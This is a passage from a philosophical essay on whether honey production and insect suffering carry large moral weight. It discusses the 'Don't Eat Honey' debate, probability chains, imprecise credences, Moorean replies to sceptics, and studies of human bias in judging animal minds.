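- The lesson to draw from it is that people should stop eating honey.

Habryka objects to the method because it relies on behaviour and mostly ignores how brains work. He points out that a video game character could pass many of the behavioural tests without being conscious. He thinks neuron counts are a better basis, though not a good one. Another commenter replied that the human cerebellum contains about 70 billion neurons and the cortex only about 15 billion, yet a person born without a cerebellum was still conscious, despite having trouble moving. That is a good reason not to rely on neuron counts alone, but it doesn't show that behaviour is any more reliable.

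The first item on the list is stronger than the argument needs. Most moral theories accept that pain is bad, as another commenter noted, and someone who thinks other things matter too can still add up pain. The last item is more telling. If a bee's suffering matters this much, so presumably does that of wild insects, which vastly outnumber farmed bees, and giving up honey is a strangely small response. Habryka also thinks checking a belief's practical consequences is one of the main ways to catch a mistake.

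Readers also found plain errors. The original essay attributed 97 percent of all animal life in industrial farming to honey, but its source for that number had left out shrimp and other marine animals. Bentham's Bulldog corrected the sentence, which now compares honey only with seven kinds of livestock. The essay also lists a "pessimism bias" among the signs of consciousness in bees but describes it as expecting something good to happen, which is the opposite. These errors have little bearing on whether honey is bad, but they are a reason to check the essay's other figures before relying on them.

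### The case against confident dismissal

The most careful defence of a high weight for bees came in a reply to Habryka, from a commenter who didn't think the essay argued well. The commenter objected to extreme confidence that bees count for very little, given how uncertain everyone is about consciousness and ethics. The commenter suggested that what makes pain bad might be quite simple and might not depend much on brain size, in which case a bee could have most of what matters. The commenter roughly guessed that a bee has 1 percent of a human's weight, which is lower than 15 percent but still enormous when multiplied by the number of bees.

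Habryka answered that he would have been much less upset by an estimate that accounted for such uncertainty. He was willing to hear an argument that seven bees might matter more than a person, but he would not trust somebody who had confidently concluded this and begun to act on it. A sceptic in the same discussion compared the essay to predicting the next number from a random number generator, where any number is possible but it is a mistake to be confident of one.

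Both sides are right about confidence. No one has the evidence to say that a bee's pain matters 15 percent as much as a human's, or that it matters less than a millionth as much. But averaging favours the high figure, as it did with the models of a bee's welfare range. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that neuron counts are the right measure and gives only 10 percent to the welfare ranges. Per kilogram, honey is then worse than chicken by a factor of

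0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 190 = 22.6

Only near certainty about neuron counts would make the average low, and this is the confidence that the commenter considers unjustified.

The commenter added a warning about this kind of averaging, which is open to the two-envelopes problem that *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* raised about the same welfare ranges. For honey, the problem can change the answer. Per portion, the calculation above makes honey 2.26 times as bad as chicken. That holds the value of the chicken constant. Holding the honey constant instead, the chicken is 2.5 times as bad as the honey on one view and a nineteenth as bad on the other:

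0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × (1/19) ≈ 2.26

Now the chicken comes out 2.26 times as bad. People probably know a chicken's feelings better than a bee's, which favours measuring in chicken units if the doubt is factual. If the doubt is moral, about whether brain size should matter, the average doesn't settle which portion is worse.

### Whether farmed bees have bad lives

All the figures so far depend on the assumption that a bee's life contains more suffering than pleasure. Linch, a writer formerly at Rethink Priorities, disputes this in *Eating Honey is (Probably) Fine, Actually* (2025). He sets aside how intensely bees feel and argues that a bee capable of intense suffering is probably capable of intense pleasure too, so the balance between them has to be worked out.

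Linch's main argument is evolutionary. Worker honeybees are sterile and pass on their genes by helping the queen reproduce. The worst outcome for a worker's genes is the collapse of the colony, which most workers never live to see. A worker that suffered while foraging or nursing larvae would also do those jobs less well. Linch infers that evolution has probably made work for the hive feel rewarding.

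He originally made a different argument, about species that have many young and lose most of them. Readers pointed out that honeybees don't fit that description, because queens live for years and workers look after the larvae, so he replaced the argument but kept the conclusion. This shows how easily people can find a plausible story about evolution to support a conclusion they already hold.

Linch's other evidence comes from beekeeping:

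- Beekeepers earn more from healthy bees, which have to navigate, forage and cooperate. A chicken raised for meat only has to grow.
- About 30 percent of young honeybees die before adulthood, a low rate for an insect.
- Bees can leave. A colony that dislikes its hive can fly off and settle elsewhere.

The beekeeper who doubted the 200,000 bee-days also questioned the essay's use of winter deaths. The beekeeper commented that wild colonies in hollow trees die at a rate of 25 to 50 percent, and that nearly 75 percent of new ones die in their first winter. Those figures make 30 percent look moderate for farmed bees, but farmed and wild bees could both have bad lives.

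Bees' freedom to leave a hive is weaker evidence that their lives there are good than it seems. Staying might show that the hive is better than the alternatives they can find, but not that life in it is good. Knight Lee, commenting on the essay, pointed out that bees that fly away abandon their larvae and cannot work out that a hole in a tree would spare them human interference. A reply below Linch's article, apparently by Bentham's Bulldog, adds that some beekeepers clip the queen's wings, that moving hives disorients bees, and that colonies tend to leave only when conditions are very bad. Linch believes wing-clipping is rare.

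The same reply argues that the worst pain is much more intense than the best pleasure, and that a painful death can outweigh a few pleasant weeks. It calls it "pretty obvious" that bees have bad lives, but then puts the author's confidence in this at about two-thirds. The essay calls honey many times worse than chicken without mentioning this doubt.

### Multiplying the probabilities

Suppose a reader gives each of the five premises a probability of 0.7. If the premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is

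0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

She should then think that the argument probably fails somewhere, even though she finds every step more likely than not. People often overlook this because agreeing with each step in turn makes it feel natural to agree with the conclusion.

This doesn't mean she can ignore the argument. If honey is 190 times as bad as chicken when all the premises hold, and does no harm otherwise, its expected harm is 0.17 × 190, or about 32 times that of chicken, even though the premises probably don't all hold. The probability of each premise would have to fall to about 0.35 for the expected harms to be equal.

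A false premise also doesn't necessarily reduce the harm to zero. If Rethink Priorities' figures are wrong and neuron counts are right, honey is still about four times as bad per kilogram. Including such cases raises the expected harm again but doesn't change the probability that all five premises are true. A long chain therefore usually lowers belief in the full argument more than it lowers the expected harm.

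The figure of 0.17 is correct only if the premises are independent, and they may well not be. If each has a probability of 0.7, the probability that all five are true can be anything from 0 to 0.7. It would be near the top of that range if one general mistake, such as reading human feelings into insects, would make most of the premises false. The correct method is to estimate how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true. Someone who has granted that bees can suffer should estimate the chance that their lives are bad on that assumption. The 7 percent figure already includes the chance that bees feel nothing, so she should not count that doubt again.

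It is easy to argue against almost anything by dividing it into stages and forgetting that success at one stage can make success at the next more likely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him an even chance at each, which made his overall chance about 2 percent, but Trump won. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance of surviving the fourth should be higher. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. People who divide a claim into many stages tend to give each one a modest probability, because very high probabilities feel overconfident, and they forget that the claim might come true by a route they haven't listed.

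A critic could do the same to the essay on honey by splitting the premise that bees have bad lives into six premises, about winter deaths, hunger, parasites, smoke, transport and inspections. At 0.7 each, all six would have a joint probability of 0.12. But bees can have bad lives without suffering in all six ways, and hunger and disease alone might be enough. Multiplying the probabilities makes sense only if the conclusion needs every premise. The first item on Habryka's list isn't needed, since people who reject utilitarianism can also object to causing pain.

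### Large numbers without a direction

The premise that bees have bad lives differs from the others because the conclusion can reverse if it is false. If bees feel less than Rethink Priorities estimates, honey does less harm. But if their lives are good, producing more honey creates more good lives, and a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible has a reason to eat it.

Let a bee's day be worth one unit of welfare if it is good and minus one unit if it is bad, and let *p* be the probability that it is bad. The expected harm of a kilogram of honey is then

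200,000 × (*p* − (1 − *p*)) = 200,000 × (2*p* − 1)

| Probability that bees' lives are bad | Expected harm of a kilogram, in units | With ten times as many bees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 160,000 | 1,600,000 |
| 2/3 | 67,000 | 670,000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −40,000 | −400,000 |

A third of the original stake remains at a probability of two-thirds, and none remains at one half, however many bees there are. Multiplying the population by ten makes the question ten times as important but gives no further reason to think that honey is bad. The table assumes that a good day is as good as a bad day is bad. If bad days are twice as bad as good days are good, the expected harm is instead zero at a probability of one third. Someone who thinks the worst pain outweighs every pleasure can therefore object to honey while thinking that most bees have good lives.

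A reader could accept that bees' lives are bad and still be unsure what eating less honey would do. Many beekeepers earn much of their income by renting hives to farmers for pollination. If honey sold less well, they might keep nearly as many bees and charge farmers more. Rethink Priorities' report on honeybees recommends measures such as planting flowers near hives and managing pesticides, and according to Linch, its list of promising interventions doesn't include eating less honey. The reply to Linch is that this changes the total by only a small factor. That is plausible for honey's share of the harm, but nobody in the exchange has estimated the factor.

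Effects on other insects could count for or against eating honey. Linch expects that wild pollinators would replace farmed bees, and that many of them, especially solitary insects, might have worse lives. The reply suggests that honeybees increase plant growth and therefore the number of wild insects. It adds that people should avoid honey if they think that insects have good lives and that eating honey reduces insect numbers.

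Two uncertain directions make a worse chain than two uncertain sizes. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that fewer farmed bees would mean more wild insects, and 0.7 to the claim that wild insects have bad lives. Cutting back on honey then does harm through this route if both claims are true, and also if both are false, because it would then remove insects with good lives. The probability of one or the other is

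0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

A third question of the same kind would bring the figure to 0.53. Each further doubt about direction moves it closer to 0.5, however many insects are involved.

### Credences without exact figures

Someone who strictly maximizes expected value would still act on a probability of 0.53 if enough were at stake. But this assumes that a guess of 0.7 is clearly different from 0.6 or 0.5, and nobody knows enough about bees to draw that distinction. Some philosophers therefore hold that a person's credence can be imprecise, meaning that a range of probabilities represents it better than any single number.

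Someone has tossed one coin ten thousand times and got heads half the time. Another coin comes from an unknown source and may be bent either way. A credence of 0.5 in heads describes both, although the evidence about them is very different. An imprecise credence could be 0.5 for the first coin and the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8 for the second.

One common rule for imprecise credences requires a person to prefer an option only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in her range. Suppose her credence that farmed bees have bad lives runs from 0.4 to 0.8, so that the expected effect of a kilogram of honey runs from 40,000 units of good to 120,000 units of harm. The rule doesn't require her to eat it or to avoid it, and that would still be true with ten times as many bees. If her credence were exactly 0.5, the expected effect would be zero, and any slight extra reason, such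 as liking the taste, would settle the matter. With the imprecise credence, a slight extra reason doesn't settle it, because the expected effect is still good at one end of the range and harmful at the other.

Imprecision about the size of an animal's welfare range matters less. A commenter on *Don't Eat Honey* put a shrimp's welfare range anywhere from a trillionth of a human's to equal to a human's. If a shrimp's life is bad, making it less bad is an improvement under either of those estimates. The imprecision matters only when helping shrimp means giving up something else, such as helping people.

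One objection is that choosing the ends of the range, say 0.4 rather than 0.35, is as arbitrary as choosing a single number. Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, raises a different objection. Suppose someone's credence that bees have bad lives runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and a bookmaker who will learn the truth offers her two bets in turn. The first costs her $10 if their lives are bad and pays $15 if they are good. The second pays $15 if their lives are bad and costs her $10 if they are good. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, but each bet has a negative expected value at one end of her range, so the rule lets her refuse both. Defenders can reply that she should judge the two bets together if she knows that both are coming. That solves the bookmaker case, but it is harder to do in ordinary life, where people rarely know what they will have to decide next.

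Imprecise credences can also be misused to declare every difficult question unanswerable. The range has to reflect the evidence, which is sometimes good enough to give an answer. If someone's credence that hens in cages have bad lives runs from 0.9 to 0.99, the hens' suffering counts against the eggs at every point in the range. Narrowing the range for honeybees to one side of the dividing line would require research that neither essay could draw on, such as estimates of how much of her life a bee spends in pain and how much she spends on things she seems to enjoy.

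## Whether an unacceptable conclusion refutes its premises

Bryan Caplan and Jeff Sebo both think taking insect suffering seriously could require enormous changes in how people live. Sebo is prepared to consider those changes, while Caplan finds them absurd and concludes that insect suffering doesn't matter. Both responses are logically consistent, so the dispute is about which is better supported.

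### One argument, two directions

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. People can use a valid argument in either direction:

- Forwards: moral concern is proportional to the capacity for feeling, insects have at least a millionth of a human's capacity, and small claims add up. Therefore insects outweigh humanity.
- Backwards: insects don't outweigh humanity. Therefore at least one of those premises is false.

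Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that the argument is valid but disagree about whether to accept its conclusion or reject a premise. McPherson, in *A Case for Ethical Veganism*, describes the same difficulty in an argument that starts from the judgement that setting fire to a cat is wrong and concludes that consuming animal products is typically wrong. Even if it is inconsistent to condemn burning cats and approve of drinking milk, the inconsistency alone doesn't show which belief to give up.

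Probabilities don't settle the matter either. If an argument is valid, a coherent person must think its conclusion at least as probable as all its premises taken together. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 in the moral premise about insects and 0.8 in the scientific one, treats them as independent, and takes it for granted that small claims add up. Her credence that both premises are true is 0.64, so her credence in the conclusion should be at least 0.64. If it is only 0.05, she has to revise her credences or assumptions, but she can restore coherence in several ways.

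| What she revises | Moral premise | Scientific premise | Both premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| The scientific premise | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The moral premise | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both premises equally | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Rejecting a premise because of what it implies is sometimes clearly right. *Revisionary Intuitionism* (Huemer 2008) mentions a principle from early set theory, roughly that for any condition you can state, there is a set of the things that meet it. The principle seems obviously true, even to people who know it is false. Mathematicians gave it up because it leads to contradictions, such as a set that both is and isn't a member of itself. The claim that insects outweigh humanity is very hard to believe, but it isn't impossible in the way a contradiction is.

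### Moore's reply to the sceptic

The British philosopher G. E. Moore gave the best-known defence of rejecting a premise merely because the conclusion is hard to believe. A sceptic argues that you don't know you have hands, because you can't rule out that you are a brain in a vat and scientists are feeding you the experiences you are having now. Moore held up his hands and said, "Here is one hand," and "here is another." Bertrand Russell made a similar argument that rested on four assumptions, and Moore replied that he was more certain that he was looking at a pencil than that any one of the four was true.

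Moore didn't explain which assumption was wrong, and critics have called the reply dogmatic. Lycan lists two other common complaints, that it begs the question and that common sense has no special authority. McPherson (2014), in *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?*, shows with an example that the reply need not be dogmatic. Four friends each work out how to split a restaurant bill. If three get $18.62 a head and the fourth gets $16.27, it is reasonable to believe the three without finding the fourth's mistake. In the same way, someone could be sure enough that humanity matters more than insects to reject the argument before knowing what is wrong with it.

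She would need to be much surer of this than of the premises, though. If one friend remembers a kitchen as beige and another, with a slightly better memory, remembers it as yellow, you might bet on yellow but shouldn't yet believe it. When the evidence on each side is nearly equal, McPherson thinks people should suspend judgement.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly has tried to explain why Moore's response to the sceptic succeeds. Anyone who accepts the sceptic's principle about knowledge must give up a huge number of judgements about particular cases, such as the judgement that she knows there is a table in front of her. Philosophers often drop a general principle because of a single counterexample, so Kelly thinks they should certainly drop one that conflicts with thousands. The argument about insects also conflicts with many ordinary judgements, for instance that it is permissible to build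 a hospital on land full of ants.

Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, replies with the example of a man who thinks a fair coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. After making this mistake about hundreds of coins, he learns the principle that each toss is independent and sees why it is true. By Kelly's reasoning, he should reject the principle because it conflicts with so many of his judgements, but obviously he should reject the judgements instead. They all came from one confusion, so their number adds very little evidence against the principle. Judgements about ants and hospitals may likewise all come from a single belief, that insects hardly matter.

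One difference between the cases helps Kelly. The gambler can come to see why his old judgements were mistaken, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong understand the argument about insects thoroughly, and one of them would still rather change the principles.

Some admirers of Moore say that science can overturn common sense but philosophy can't. Rinard answers that science itself depends on philosophical assumptions. According to special relativity, whether two events happen at the same time depends on the observer's frame of reference. A rival theory keeps the common-sense view that simultaneity is absolute, and no experiment could decide between them. Physicists prefer relativity because it is simpler, and the claim that simpler theories are better is philosophical. If that claim can overturn common sense about time, an equally well-supported ethical principle might overturn common sense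 about insects.

### When common sense deserves to win

In *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* (2009), McPherson proposes five signs that a common-sense belief has better support than the argument against it. His 2014 essay applies them to the belief that drinking milk is permissible. He doesn't discuss insects, but the same tests can be extended to them, as in the last column.

| Test | "I have hands" | "Drinking milk is permissible" | "Humanity outweighs insects" |
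|---|---|---|---|
| How confident are people? | Overwhelmingly | Fairly, but less so | Very |
| Do people outside philosophy agree? | Almost all | Most, with a committed minority against | Almost all |
| How much else would have to change? | Nearly every belief about the world | Some ethical beliefs | A large share of ethical beliefs |
| Would giving it up undermine ordinary ways of finding things out? | Yes | No | No |
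| Is there a credible explanation of why people would believe it even if it were false? | No | Yes | Yes |

McPherson concludes that Moore's reply falls well short in the case of milk. It is stronger against the argument about insects, because people are surer of the belief being challenged and would have to give up much more. It is still weaker than Moore's original reply, mainly because people have an obvious interest in ranking themselves first.

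The tests are comparative, so whether it is reasonable to keep a belief depends on the strength of the argument against it. In the seventeenth century it was reasonable to be certain that a brick has no empty space in it, but rapping on a brick to show that it is solid does not answer modern atomic theory. McPherson also strongly suspects that people who took racial inequality for granted could not reasonably have kept that belief after understanding the best arguments against it. Moore never included a moral claim in his list of certainties.

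### Making judgements and principles fit

Moral philosophers more often rely on a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. It has three steps:

1. Collect considered judgements about particular cases, leaving out those made in the grip of strong emotion or self-interest.
2. Look for general principles that explain them.
3. Adjust judgements and principles until they fit together.

Suppose someone believes that pain matters no less when the one who feels it is simple, that sparing more individuals the same pain is better, that insects can feel a little, and that sacrificing humanity for insects would be wrong. Because there are so many insects, these beliefs are very hard to reconcile. She could accept Kagan's hierarchical view, limit how far small claims can be added together, lower her estimate of what insects feel, or give up the last belief. Each option has drawbacks, and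 careful people who weigh them differently will reach different conclusions.

Rawls wanted people to consider every plausible moral view and the arguments for it before settling on their own, a method he called wide reflective equilibrium. Considering these arguments makes the method less conservative, because some of them claim that certain judgements come from prejudice. But the result still depends on how a person would react to the arguments. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out that people might study all the arguments about coin tosses and still commit the gambler's fallacy. McPherson adds that a believer in astrology might be so confident that no new information would change his mind, which wouldn't be a good defence of astrology. One can repair the method by asking how people ought to react instead of how they would, but then it amounts to telling them to follow the evidence.

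Reflective equilibrium therefore allows people to reject a principle because of what it implies, but doesn't require them to. Someone who rejects a principle because she finds its conclusion absurd still has to find a set of principles that she can accept and that doesn't imply that conclusion.

### What seems true

An intuition is a judgement that seems true before any argument for it. Huemer thinks all justification for moral beliefs ultimately comes from intuitions, which he compares to observations. When something looks a certain way, people have a reason to believe it is that way unless there is evidence of an illusion, and he thinks moral appearances work similarly. On this view, the intuition that humanity matters more than insects counts as evidence even if nobody has derived it from a theory.

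This view helps both sides, because the premises also rest on intuitions, such as that agony is bad whoever feels it and that two animals in agony is worse than one. A critic who refused to trust any intuition would have to give up the objection to the argument for insects as well as the argument itself. Huemer expects that separating reliable intuitions from biased ones will lead to a morality quite unlike common sense, and one of the ideas he is suspicious of is that human interests matter far more than those of other animals.

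Huemer and Caplan have argued about this directly. Caplan takes as a premise that the suffering of intelligent beings is much more important than that of less intelligent ones, which he says "strikes most of us as highly intuitive". Huemer answers in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value* that this intuition has several likely sources of bias, and that the theories meant to explain what is special about humans are terrible.

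Caplan's premise improves on simply finding the conclusion absurd, because it identifies a mistake in the argument. But "much more important" isn't enough to avoid the conclusion. With the stipulated millionth, insects amount to ten trillion human equivalents. Their lower intelligence would have to make their suffering count more than 1,250 times less to bring that total below the number of people alive, and an intuition that intelligence matters "much more" is too vague to establish a discount that large. Caplan could fall back on Moore's reply and say that he is surer of the ranking than of any formula for it.

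### Extreme implications as a check

Oliver Habryka gives a more practical reason for reasoning backwards. In the discussion of *Don't Eat Honey*, he calls noticing that a belief has extreme implications "one of the core feedback loops" for correcting beliefs. Unlike an engineer whose bridge falls down, someone who miscalculates the moral importance of bees may never find out, so ignoring one of the few warning signs is risky.

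Habryka doesn't think the check is infallible, and says an argument might occasionally bring him to a conclusion this implausible, although none ever has. But he thinks nobody understands the foundations of morality well enough to be sure of something that conflicts with nearly every other moral intuition. A sceptic in the same discussion adds that people could construct arguments of similar quality for hundreds or thousands of conclusions. If so, where those conclusions conflict, most of the arguments must be wrong, and someone who accepted every argument she couldn't refute would soon hold contradictory beliefs.

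A commenter who disagreed with Habryka gives moral intuitions little weight, except as reasons not to violate norms or act uncooperatively. The commenter thinks such intuitions often come from sources that have little to do with what people would care about on reflection. On this view, an intuition can be a good reason not to harm people for the sake of bees without being evidence that bees matter less.

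The check also fails if the absurd conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. One reader imagined two dozen bees stinging a person, who dies of an allergic reaction, and asked whether the bees' deaths were the greater part of the tragedy. The reader was relying on an estimate that bees suffer 15 percent as intensely as humans. Applied to deaths, that figure would make 24 bees count for 3.6 people, which seems ridiculous. Another reader replied that a bee might feel pain as badly as a person while its death is far less bad, because a person's death also destroys plans and relationships. The bee example is a problem only for those who think the badness of a death depends on the capacity for pain.

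Habryka's advice is sound as a reason to recheck the argument. If someone rechecks it and finds no mistake, the warning still lowers the probability of the conclusion, by an amount that depends on how often true conclusions would trigger the same warning.

### Fischer on where the blame belongs

In *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, Fischer defends the Moral Weight Project against people who reject its estimates because of what they imply. He imagines the project finding that chickens and humans have the same welfare range. For a utilitarian, this would probably mean moving a huge share of present-day charity from people to animals. Fischer thinks rejecting the finding for that reason would be a mistake, and compares doing so to shooting the messenger.

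He argues that the finding has no practical implications by itself. Getting from a chicken's welfare range to a charity's budget also requires a moral theory and many claims about what charities achieve, and these deserve as much suspicion as the finding. If one part deserves more blame than the rest, he thinks it is utilitarianism, which judges acts only by outcomes, counts only welfare, gives no priority to one's own species and adds everything up. Because there are so many animals, such a theory will probably have radical implications even if animals feel far less than people do.

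The argument about insects bears this out, because even on its assumption that an insect has only a millionth of a human's capacity for feeling, the total for all insects is 1,250 times the total for humans. The size of the estimate matters much more in the argument about honey, where weighting animals by neurons can reverse the ranking of honey and chicken per portion. Doubt about the estimates is therefore a reasonable objection to the argument about honey, but people who reject the argument about insects as a whole will need a different objection.

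Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't guarantee that we can keep our ordinary priorities either. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong give a parallel argument for rights-based views of morality. If beings that can consciously deliberate as well as humans deserve at least equal rights, and AI systems will soon be able to deliberate that way, then very large numbers of machines could have claims that compete with ours.

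Defenders of utilitarianism might reply that their theory has strong support and the estimates of animals' feelings have very little, so we should give up the estimates first. Fischer says this is circular. Part of the evidence for utilitarianism is that it fits common judgements about right and wrong. If it fits them only on the assumption that animals feel much less than people, then its fit can't be used to show that the assumption is true.

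That is correct, but a utilitarian can avoid the circle by comparing whole packages of beliefs. Utilitarianism with low weights for animals fits common judgements better than utilitarianism with high weights, which supports the low weights if common judgements are evidence at all. However, a package without utilitarianism, such as a rights theory for humans combined with high welfare ranges for animals, may fit just as well. Common judgements can therefore be evidence against the combination of utilitarianism and high weights without showing which of the two is wrong.

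Fischer also denies that low weights for animals are obvious enough to assume. Some theories of welfare put animals and humans on a par, though no one designed them to do so. If welfare depends on the proportion of desires satisfied, for example, a chicken that gets nine of the ten things it wants does as well as a person who gets 90 out of 100. Fischer concedes that anyone with good reason to hold a theory that favours humans also has good reason to reject equality.

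### Moral verdicts and empirical estimates

Fischer also objects that a moral verdict shouldn't overturn an empirical estimate. Nobody should dispute the death toll from preventable diseases just to escape a demanding duty to help. Fischer thinks it is equally perverse to deny that chickens feel intense pain just to avoid what we would owe them if they did. He admits that the project's method includes philosophical assumptions, but says if the method is broken, it must be "broken on its own terms".

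A surprising result can show that a method is broken if the result is implausible as a claim about the animals themselves, as when two of the project's models ranked nematodes above shrimp. A result doesn't show that the method is broken just because charities would have to change their budgets.

It may not even be implausible that chickens can feel pleasure and pain as intensely as humans. Fischer raises the possibility that a more sophisticated mind makes finer distinctions within the same range of intensity. A human might distinguish 99 levels of pain below the worst and a chicken only three, even though the worst is equally bad for both. Humans can also hold only about four items in mind at once, which leaves little room for chickens to do much worse. That may matter if pleasure and pain exist to help animals choose between options. Fischer presents these points as reasons not to be shocked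 by equality rather than as evidence for it.

His objection holds for the disease example because the number of deaths doesn't depend on anyone's moral views. Intuitions about insects are harder to classify. Someone who feels sure that a billion ants can't outweigh a person may be assuming that ants feel almost nothing. She can find out by supposing that each ant suffers as much as she would. If she changes her mind, her intuition was an opinion about ants' feelings, and biologists may be able to correct it. If she doesn't, it is a moral intuition, and it counts against the premise that concern is proportional to the capacity for feeling.

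### How far belief should fall

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, shows how much difference an intuition should make. If the two premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, and we assume for simplicity that the conclusion is true only if both premises are, then the conclusion has a probability of 0.64 before we consider the intuition.

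Now treat the feeling that the conclusion is absurd as a piece of evidence. Suppose people would have this feeling 95 percent of the time if the conclusion were false, and only 5 percent of the time if it were true. The feeling is then 19 times likelier if the conclusion is false, and the probability that it is true falls to

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36 × 19) ≈ 0.09

If people would have the feeling 90 percent of the time when the conclusion is false and 60 percent of the time when it is true, the feeling is only 1.5 times likelier, and the probability is

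0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36 × 1.5) ≈ 0.54

| How many times likelier the feeling is if the conclusion is false | Probability of the conclusion | Probability of each premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 19 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The conclusion is more likely false than true when the ratio is above about 1.8. Even at a ratio of 19, each premise still has a probability of nearly one half, so someone can be confident that the argument fails without having any idea which premise is wrong.

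When the premises start with unequal probabilities, the less probable one loses more. If the scientific premise starts at 0.9 and the moral premise at 0.7, a ratio of 19 lowers them to 0.75 and 0.26 respectively. This supports the utilitarian's idea of suspecting the least well-supported part first, although for insects that part could well be the moral premise.

Fischer would object to the fall in the scientific premise's probability, since a moral feeling has changed an estimate of what insects can feel. We can remove that effect by assuming that the feeling depends only on whether the moral premise is true. If both premises again start at 0.8 and the ratio is 19, the scientific premise stays at 0.8, the moral premise falls to 0.17, and the conclusion has a probability of about 0.14. Accepting Fischer's point about empirical estimates therefore leaves his figures for animals unchanged,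 but the conclusion that insects outweigh humanity is still improbable.

The simplifying assumption makes the conclusion look somewhat less likely than it should. Insects might outweigh humanity for reasons that neither premise mentions, such as Schweitzer's view that life itself is sacred. If there were a 25 percent chance of this whenever a premise was false, the conclusion's probability would start at 0.73, and at a ratio of 19 it would fall to 0.12 instead of 0.09. It is also a mistake to count the intuition twice, since someone who set her credences at 0.8 after thinking about where the premises lead has already allowed for it. As with honey, a low probability can still leave a large expected harm.

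The ratio matters far more than these refinements. A ratio of 19 requires that people would rarely find the conclusion absurd if it were true. But people who have always put their own species first might find it absurd whether or not it is true. In that case the ratio would be close to 1, and their reaction would be almost no evidence against it.

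## How reliable intuitions about animals are

People have no independent standard for checking their intuitions about how an animal's pain compares with a person's. Forecasters learn over time how far to trust their judgement by seeing whether their predictions came true, but nobody ever finds out whether a chicken's broken leg hurts as much as a person's. Fischer therefore calls these intuitions uncalibrated, and he thinks this leaves them open to bias.

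People often confuse the variety of suffering an animal can experience with its intensity. A chicken may be incapable of grieving for a friend, but grief doesn't necessarily hurt more at any given moment than a broken limb. People also infer that because they can't imagine being a chicken, its pain must be very different from theirs, and then that it must be milder. Neither inference is valid. Extreme pain overwhelms everything else a mind can do, so it may be the experience in which humans and other animals are most alike.

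The lack of calibration is a problem for both sides. Someone who feels sure that a bee's pain is almost as bad as her own has had no feedback either, and nobody has been able to check Fischer's default assumption that species differ little. His point about calibration supports wide uncertainty about what animals feel, but it does not show that they feel as much as we do.

It also concerns only one of the two judgements people make when they rank humans above bees. They judge how intensely a bee feels and how much its feelings matter. Either judgement can be biased without the other, and psychologists have found signs of bias in both.

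### What calling an animal food does

*The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing of animals* (Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian, 2011) reports an experiment in which 80 American adults read about Bennett's tree kangaroo, a marsupial from Papua New Guinea. One group read a plain description. A second read that storms often knock the animals out of trees and kill them. A third read that local people collect and eat the ones that storms kill, and a fourth read that local people hunt and eat the animals. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how much the animal would suffer if harmed and how much it deserved moral treatment.

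Both groups that read about eating gave lower ratings for suffering than the group that read the plain description. Ratings did not differ detectably between hunting and collecting, or between accidental death and the plain description, so the label "food" seems to have mattered more than the killing. None of the participants had been to Papua New Guinea, so they were not excusing their own eating of the animal. They had also learned nothing about its nerves or behaviour that would justify a lower rating.

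The evidence is thin. Each group had about 20 people, and the test result for suffering doesn't match its reported significance level. The label's overall effect on moral concern did not reach the usual standard of significance. Bratanova and colleagues infer that the label reduces concern indirectly, by making the animal seem less able to suffer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the label's effect on perceived capacity to suffer than about its effect on moral concern.

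Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2011) reported in *Don't Mind Meat?* that people attribute less of a mind to animals they consider suitable for eating, and that they deny animals' minds more when they expect to eat meat soon. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the work in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* and found support for the original finding, though their result was weaker.

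Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues found in *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern* that vegetarians and vegans attribute greater mental capacities to most kinds of animals than meat-eaters do. We can't tell from this difference who is wrong. Meat-eaters may play down animals' minds to feel better about eating meat, but vegetarians have a motive to exaggerate them. People who already thought animals had rich minds may also have been more likely to give up meat.

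Few people in rich countries eat insects, but Bratanova and colleagues suggest that labels other than "food", such as "pest", may also draw attention to some features of an animal and away from others. If so, people who think of insects mainly as pests may underestimate what insects feel.

### Favouring humans when the suffering is equal

To study the second judgement, researchers have to hold suffering constant. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) asked 250 Americans whether to give a life-saving medicine to a cognitively impaired human or to a chimpanzee, and told them that all the humans and chimpanzees could suffer equally. Even when the chimpanzee had the greater mental capacities, 66 percent favoured the human and 14 percent the chimpanzee. In a second study, some of the chimpanzees had human or superhuman intelligence. When the chimpanzee was more intelligent than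 the human, 53 percent favoured the human and 29 percent the chimpanzee.

This looks like speciesism, which means giving a being less moral weight merely because of its species. The researchers excluded 41 people from the first study because they rated the chimpanzees' minds below the humans' after reading that the two were the same, so some people find it hard to keep the factual question separate from the moral one.

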